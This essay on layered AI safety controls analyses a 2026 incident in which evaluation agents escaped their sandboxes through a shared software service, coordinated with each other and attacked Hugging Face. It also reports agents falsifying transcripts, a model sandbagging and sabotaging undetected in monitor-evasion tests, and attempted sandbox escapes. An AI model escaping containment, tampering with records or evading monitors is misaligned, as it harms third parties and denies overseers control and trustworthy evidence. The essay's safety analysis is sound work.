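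### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 showed what happens when most of these safeguards are absent. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

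The technical report that OpenAI published in August makes it possible to go through the layers one at a time.

| Safeguard | Its state during the July evaluation |
|---|---|
| Training | Present, but some of it had rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour |
| Classifiers | Switched off on purpose |
| Commercial instructions and auto-review | Not in use |
| Reasoning monitor | The later system was not yet running |
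| Network isolation | In place and relied on, but it failed |
| Security alerts | Working, but the alert in June did not lead staff to stop the run |

OpenAI had a sound reason to switch off the classifiers, which would have blocked the tasks it was using to measure the models' full capabilities. But with them off, the test relied almost entirely on isolation for protection, much as Uber relied on one person in the driver's seat after it disabled Volvo's automatic braking.

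The isolation had a common cause of failure. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but many of them installed software through one shared service that could reach the internet. Flaws in that service gave the agents a way out, and the service also let them contact each other. An analyst who examined each sandbox alone might have found nothing wrong.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but the share that escaped is not a useful failure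 rate for the isolation, because the escapes were not independent and others could follow once a few agents had found a route.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Monitors and investigators both use transcripts as evidence. OpenAI says that it observed tampering with records of tool use, but that none of it affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records, but an outsider can't tell, and METR did not set out to check OpenAI's report.

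METR's own investigation was limited. Its team spent six days on the premises and concentrated on one week of activity. It relied heavily on AI agents to sort through the material, though it says they are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its staff say they stand by their conclusions, and the basic facts match OpenAI's account.

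### The alarm that did not stop the run

The failure to act on warnings is at least as instructive as the failure of the sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a later security incident did not know how significant this was.

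On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A second alarm followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity brought down the shared service. Staff then took the service offline, blocked the routes they had found and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again by another route. As with the Therac-25, correcting one fault had left another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's report shows that OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs.

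In a chemical plant, an alarm is credited as a protection layer only if a trained operator knows how to respond and has time to do it. OpenAI's staff had enough time, about two weeks between the first alarm and the attack on Hugging Face, but they apparently had no rule that made stopping the default.

OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to more of its research, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert, which would make it more like a trip than an alarm.

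OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Based on retrospective tests, it also believes that the commercial safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. Both claims are plausible, because nearly every safeguard was missing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with these events in mind, so success on them is weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next accident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

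The incident also suggests a cheaper measure than another monitor, which is to remove impossible tasks or give agents an accepted way to give up. This could have prevented many of the attempts to get out. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with each other. In the hierarchy of controls, removing the source of a hazard comes before adding protection against it.

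### Independence as a condition of work

OpenAI's report calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal, an approach a process engineer would find familiar, and says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. The company is adding two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the wider group of computers, and is working to prevent an agent from altering its own network limits. It also plans to have its own models attack the defences regularly as a form of periodic testing, although models from the same developer may overlook the same gaps.

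OpenAI also made the new safeguards a condition of operation. It said many research jobs involving Astra would stay paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the stricter standard. The requirement works like an operating limit at a nuclear facility, where work stops if a credited control is unavailable. It goes further than most of what Stelling and colleagues found in the written frameworks.

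The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. It wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Such a log would give analysts the kind of operating data that nuclear regulators collect, but they could calculate failure rates only if the companies also recorded how often each safeguard worked.

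### What it means to call monitoring an additional layer

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it called alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". In the model's system card, a longer safety document, OpenAI wrote of the underlying alignment that "There is no substitute for this" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

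In its safety argument, OpenAI credits training as a safety control and treats the monitor as a backup. There is a good case for this order. It is better that a model not attempt harm than that somebody have to catch it, and OpenAI is cautious not to rely on a monitor it knows can fail.

Training cannot be an independent layer against its own failure. In an unmitigated analysis of a misaligned agent, analysts would assume that the training had failed and then look for whatever else keeps the harm tolerable. If nothing can substitute for alignment, they may find no such safeguard for the worst cases.

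OpenAI still treats the monitor as more than ordinary equipment. It runs the monitor on all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a comment that reasoning monitoring is "a core part of our misalignment safety". A breakdown of the monitor would show whether the safety argument relies on it. If a credited trip failed, its owner would have to repair it within a set time or stop the process. OpenAI does not say in its safety overview whether Astra would keep working if the monitor failed.

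OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI says that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. These are reasons to expect that the monitor will be needed less often, but they don't make it more likely to work when it is needed.

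The tests may depend on the model's cooperation. Transformer reports that, according to the system card, if Astra secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Some researchers worry that a misaligned model could therefore mislead developers about how well they can monitor it. There is no public evidence that Astra has distorted its results in this way, but a reviewer could not assign the monitor a low failure probability based on tests that the model might be able to influence.

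A monitor can also become less reliable when something else changes. Part of Astra's reasoning is no longer in ordinary language because OpenAI adopted a more efficient design, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the first news report of this had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that called reasoning monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

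If OpenAI credited the monitor, change control would require a review before the company adopted any new model design that made reasoning harder to follow. The review would have to show that the monitor still met its required failure rate or that another layer made up the difference. As long as the monitor is only an additional layer, it can lose much of its value without anyone having to revise the safety argument.

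## Whether AI deployment should require credited independent layers

AI companies largely decide for themselves which safeguards to put around a model and how much to rely on each. A regulator could instead make them name the safeguards their safety argument relies on, show that these work independently, and stop the model when one is out of order.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, comes close to asking for credited independent layers. After leaving the company in 2026, he wrote that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where layers of redundancy keep one person's mistake from causing a catastrophe, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that training a model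 to behave isn't enough, and calls for better ways to control agents. It would use legal liability and standards for how companies are run to get companies to adopt these controls.

Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, opposes a general slowdown. He called the worries of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "distraction" and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). He said the labs should shut if experiments have become unsafe. The White House favours what President Trump calls "self-policing". OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory rules based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

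### Why a simple layer should carry the claim

The main argument for credited layers is that nobody can verify that a large model is reliable enough when failure could be catastrophic. Robinson warns that today's tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. The company therefore relies heavily on isolation, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engineers can test a barrier that blocks all outside traffic much more thoroughly than they can test the model behind it.

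Crediting a control would also mean testing it regularly. Robinson cites a recent incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. OpenAI now has a stop system called the Control Room, which halts the output of a research job within 35 seconds of receiving a command. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own switches. If OpenAI credited the Control Room, the company would have to test it on a schedule and stop the research whenever it was down. OpenAI would also have to time the whole response, because the 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to notice the trouble and give the command.

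Requiring credited layers would also help control changes to safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' safety commitments had become weaker or vaguer in later versions, often without a change log or a justification. An outsider then can't tell a sensible revision from a lower standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from its most capable models, and let the company's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group. If nobody has written down what each safeguard must achieve, a company can weaken one without breaking any stated requirement.

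### An agent that pays invoices

To illustrate which controls deserve credit, suppose a company lets an AI agent make 10,000 payments a month, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10, are wrong. An employee who must approve each payment catches 90 per cent of these errors, leaving one a month.

The company adds a second model that also catches 90 per cent of errors. If the model and the employee miss errors independently, about one error gets through every ten months. But both read the same invoices, and a good forgery may get past both. If the model misses half of what the employee missed, about one error gets through every two months, five times as many as the company expects.

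The employee's 90 per cent catch rate is also doubtful. In a month of 20 working days, the employee has to approve 500 payments a day, or about one a minute, and only one payment every two days is wrong. The company could measure the real rate by planting 1,000 wrong payments over several months. If the employee misses 100 of them, the company can test the second model on those 100. If the model catches 50, it halves the remaining errors, whereas a protection layer in a process plant must achieve a tenfold reduction.

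A cap enforced by the bank, by contrast, limits the daily loss whatever the models do. Suppose the average payment is $200, so the agent pays out about $67,000 a day. The bank refuses any single payment above $5,000 and stops all payments once the day's total reaches $100,000. If a criminal hijacks the agent and every payment is fraudulent, the company loses at most $100,000 a day. The total loss still depends on how soon somebody notices. If the company checks its account only once a week, it could lose $700,000.

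The cap does almost nothing about the ten ordinary errors, because most are far below $5,000. But ten errors of $200 cost only $2,000 a month, which the company can probably afford. The unmitigated accident is a hijacked agent that sends out all the money it can reach. The company should credit the cap because it makes that loss tolerable. It can keep the employee and the second model as ordinary safeguards and judge them by whether they save more than they cost.

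Crediting the cap brings duties like those for a high-level trip on a petrol tank.

| Duty | What it means for the cap |
|---|---|
| Written function | The bank refuses payments above $5,000 and stops all payments at $100,000 a day |
| Independence | The agent has no login that can change the cap, and the cap covers every account the agent can use |
| Testing | Each month, staff try to send $5,001 to another of the company's own accounts, and check the daily stop as well |
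| Outages | The agent stops paying if the bank cannot confirm that the cap is active |
| Changes | Someone who does not run the agent must approve any increase, with written reasons |
| Reports | Staff record every payment that the cap should have stopped but didn't |

The cap can also stop legitimate payments, for instance at the end of a busy month. The managers will then want to raise it, so the rule about changes matters.

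### Failure rates that keep changing

An AI safeguard may stop working over time, because attackers search for its gaps and developers keep replacing the models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Even a published number can be hard to use. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, 10,000 similar runs would produce about 150 attempts. This is the frequency of demands on the sandbox, not its probability of failure, and either figure could change with the next model.

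The best reply is that credit doesn't have to depend on a probability, as DOE's grading of nuclear controls shows. The company in the payment example can likewise credit the bank's cap without knowing how often agents are hijacked. But nobody can then calculate whether the credited layers are enough, so more depends on the reviewer's judgement.

The objection is much stronger against assigning a fixed failure rate to a classifier or monitor, as chemical plants do with relief valves. A developer could reasonably claim a failure rate for one model version and one set of attacks, but would have to test again after every significant change to either.

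### Checking text and limiting actions

The Simplex architecture puts a simple, trusted program in charge of a complicated one. This works well for sorting, because a few lines of code can check whether a list is in order, but no short program can check whether a long report is honest or whether software contains subtle sabotage. Developers therefore use models to check other models, and the checker is almost as hard to verify as the model it checks.

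A developer can avoid much of this problem by limiting the actions an agent can take. The bank can refuse a payment above $5,000 without interpreting the invoice, and a network barrier can block a message regardless of its content.

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that are each permitted. In a July 2026 post about models that work for days or weeks, OpenAI said that checking one action at a time no longer shows what such a model is trying to do. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. The monitor is useful, but the evidence is too limited to justify crediting it, because the cases were few and already known. The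 user can also tell the model to continue after a pause.

A limit on the total is simpler to verify. The bank's daily cap applies whether the agent sends 20 large payments or 500 small ones. Developers could set similar limits on files deleted, messages sent or computing power used, though a limit is harder to choose when the harm is harder to add up than money.

Text alone can cause harm. If a model explains how to make a weapon, no limit on its later actions can take the answer back. Developers have training, classifiers and checks on who may use the model, but none of these can easily earn credit today. A regulator could treat such cases as DOE treats a nuclear facility that cannot get below its dose guideline, and require the developer to justify the remaining risk each year. If the justification were too weak, the developer could still offer the model without the dangerous ability, or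 only to vetted users.

### What the layers cost

Safeguards take time and money, and they can make a model less useful. A cautious classifier will block some legitimate questions from chemists, and an approver delays every payment. Dung and Mai call such drawbacks a "safety tax". Their extreme example is a ban on building AI more capable than the systems of 2010. It would prevent catastrophes, but many developers would refuse to follow it.

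OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past its network isolation on 20 September 2026. These delays are a disadvantage for a company with strong competitors, but the pause also shows that a leading developer can stop this work for that long.

Crediting only a few controls reduces the burden. In the payment example, the cap delays hardly any ordinary payments, while the approver takes up a full working day. A company also loses less to its competitors if they have the same costs. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before building more capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would assess how well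 people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

Huang's reliance on liability lets each company find the cheapest protection, and it works when the company can pay for the damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he could accept some harm to outsiders if it were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but he considers unbounded damage a very different situation. Credited limits therefore complement liability, because a hard limit can keep the damage small enough for a company to compensate people.

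### When a list of layers reassures too much

Mowshowitz also worries about safety documents that rely on lists of risks and measures. He thinks OpenAI's list for training is good, but doubts that completing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To turn a list of safeguards into such an argument, a developer would have to say, for each accident, which safeguards would stop it and why the failure of one would not defeat the others. Crediting makes this harder to skip, because the developer may count only the safeguards it can defend.

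This answers only part of the worry, because a safety argument cannot cover an accident that nobody has imagined. Hard limits help somewhat. For example, a model with no internet connection cannot carry out a plan that needs one, whether or not the designers foresaw the plan. But a more capable model may find a gap in the limit that the designers did not foresee. This is a reason to give such a model access to important systems more slowly, even when every credited control has passed its tests.

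### OpenAI's plan for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's rules for training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report. The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

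The last rule comes closest to crediting, because OpenAI can tell whether a flaw invalidates its argument only if it has stated which safeguards the argument relies on. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

In its November account, OpenAI said which safeguards it relies on at each stage. It depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system as a model gains wider access. This is a rough statement of credit, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. OpenAI therefore relies more on training, the safeguard hardest to verify, just as the model gains the ability to do more harm. A regulator could ask OpenAI to identify, at the safety review it requires before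 each stage, which controls would still work if the training had failed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says their access falls short of Altman's pledge.

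Apollo will place six people within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining safeguards, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third and fourth claims are not independent. If a model can hide its reasoning, the fourth is false and the evidence for the third is much weaker, because the monitors may have missed attempts.

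OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it separately, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A report written under these terms is better than a company's own summary, but OpenAI still controls much of the evidence.

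Independence within OpenAI also depends on whether staff feel free to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their abrupt dismissal from the company's safety staff and say it has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety case programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Their account is one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, OpenAI's dissenting reports will be weaker, because company employees write them too.

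### The White House accord and official guidance

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four "layers of controls and audits". Each company monitors and controls its models, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

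A process engineer would count at most one protection layer here, because only the model controls could stop an accident. The other three layers check whether those controls work. Such checks are worth having, and Buncefield badly needed them.

The accord calls for assurance that "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could confirm this without learning which controls the safety argument relies on, or whether they are enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not set up a common auditor or testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. It also reports that the text allows for the measures to become law later.

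The most practical duties are in ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, published on 16 October by the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend that operators have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Before restarting the agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. A nuclear plant's operating limits impose similar requirements, but the agencies apply the practices to all such controls without distinguishing the ones the safety argument needs.

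Some requirements are already law. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting set criteria.

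None of these arrangements appears to separate credited safeguards from ordinary ones. A regulator could add the distinction without replacing them. Each developer would list the accidents that could do the most harm if every safeguard failed, identify the controls its safety argument relies on for each, and state when it would stop the model. The outside auditors would then know what to test first. This duty should apply only where the harm without safeguards would be severe, so that a company whose chatbot recommends films doesn't have to write a safety case.

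### Anthropic's change to its own pledge

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

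The reason was competition. If Anthropic paused while a rival with weaker safeguards caught up or moved ahead, the pause might slow a relatively careful developer and do little to reduce the overall danger. This argument is serious, and it has no close parallel at a petrol depot, where leaving one tank empty removes that tank's risk whatever the neighbours do. Outsiders could also learn more from detailed risk reports than from a pledge Anthropic had never had to carry out.

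Transformer called Anthropic's February change "The end of voluntary pauses". Under the risk management approach that Stelling and colleagues use, a developer should commit to pausing when it can't achieve the controls it needs. The change shows how companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could weaken their standards together. Even if a model had the same abilities and the same missing safeguard as before, Anthropic's duty to pause would now depend on how close its rivals were. This is reclassification through a new rule, written by the company that benefits from it.

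A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks gives little protection against such a change, because a company can write a weaker framework and comply with that. Companies should need an outside body's approval before relaxing a credited control, as nuclear operators need their regulator's approval for changes that could undermine a safety analysis. Anthropic could still argue that a pause would only help a less careful rival, but it would have to present evidence about the rival and the remaining risk. The regulator could respond by imposing the same requirement on both companies.
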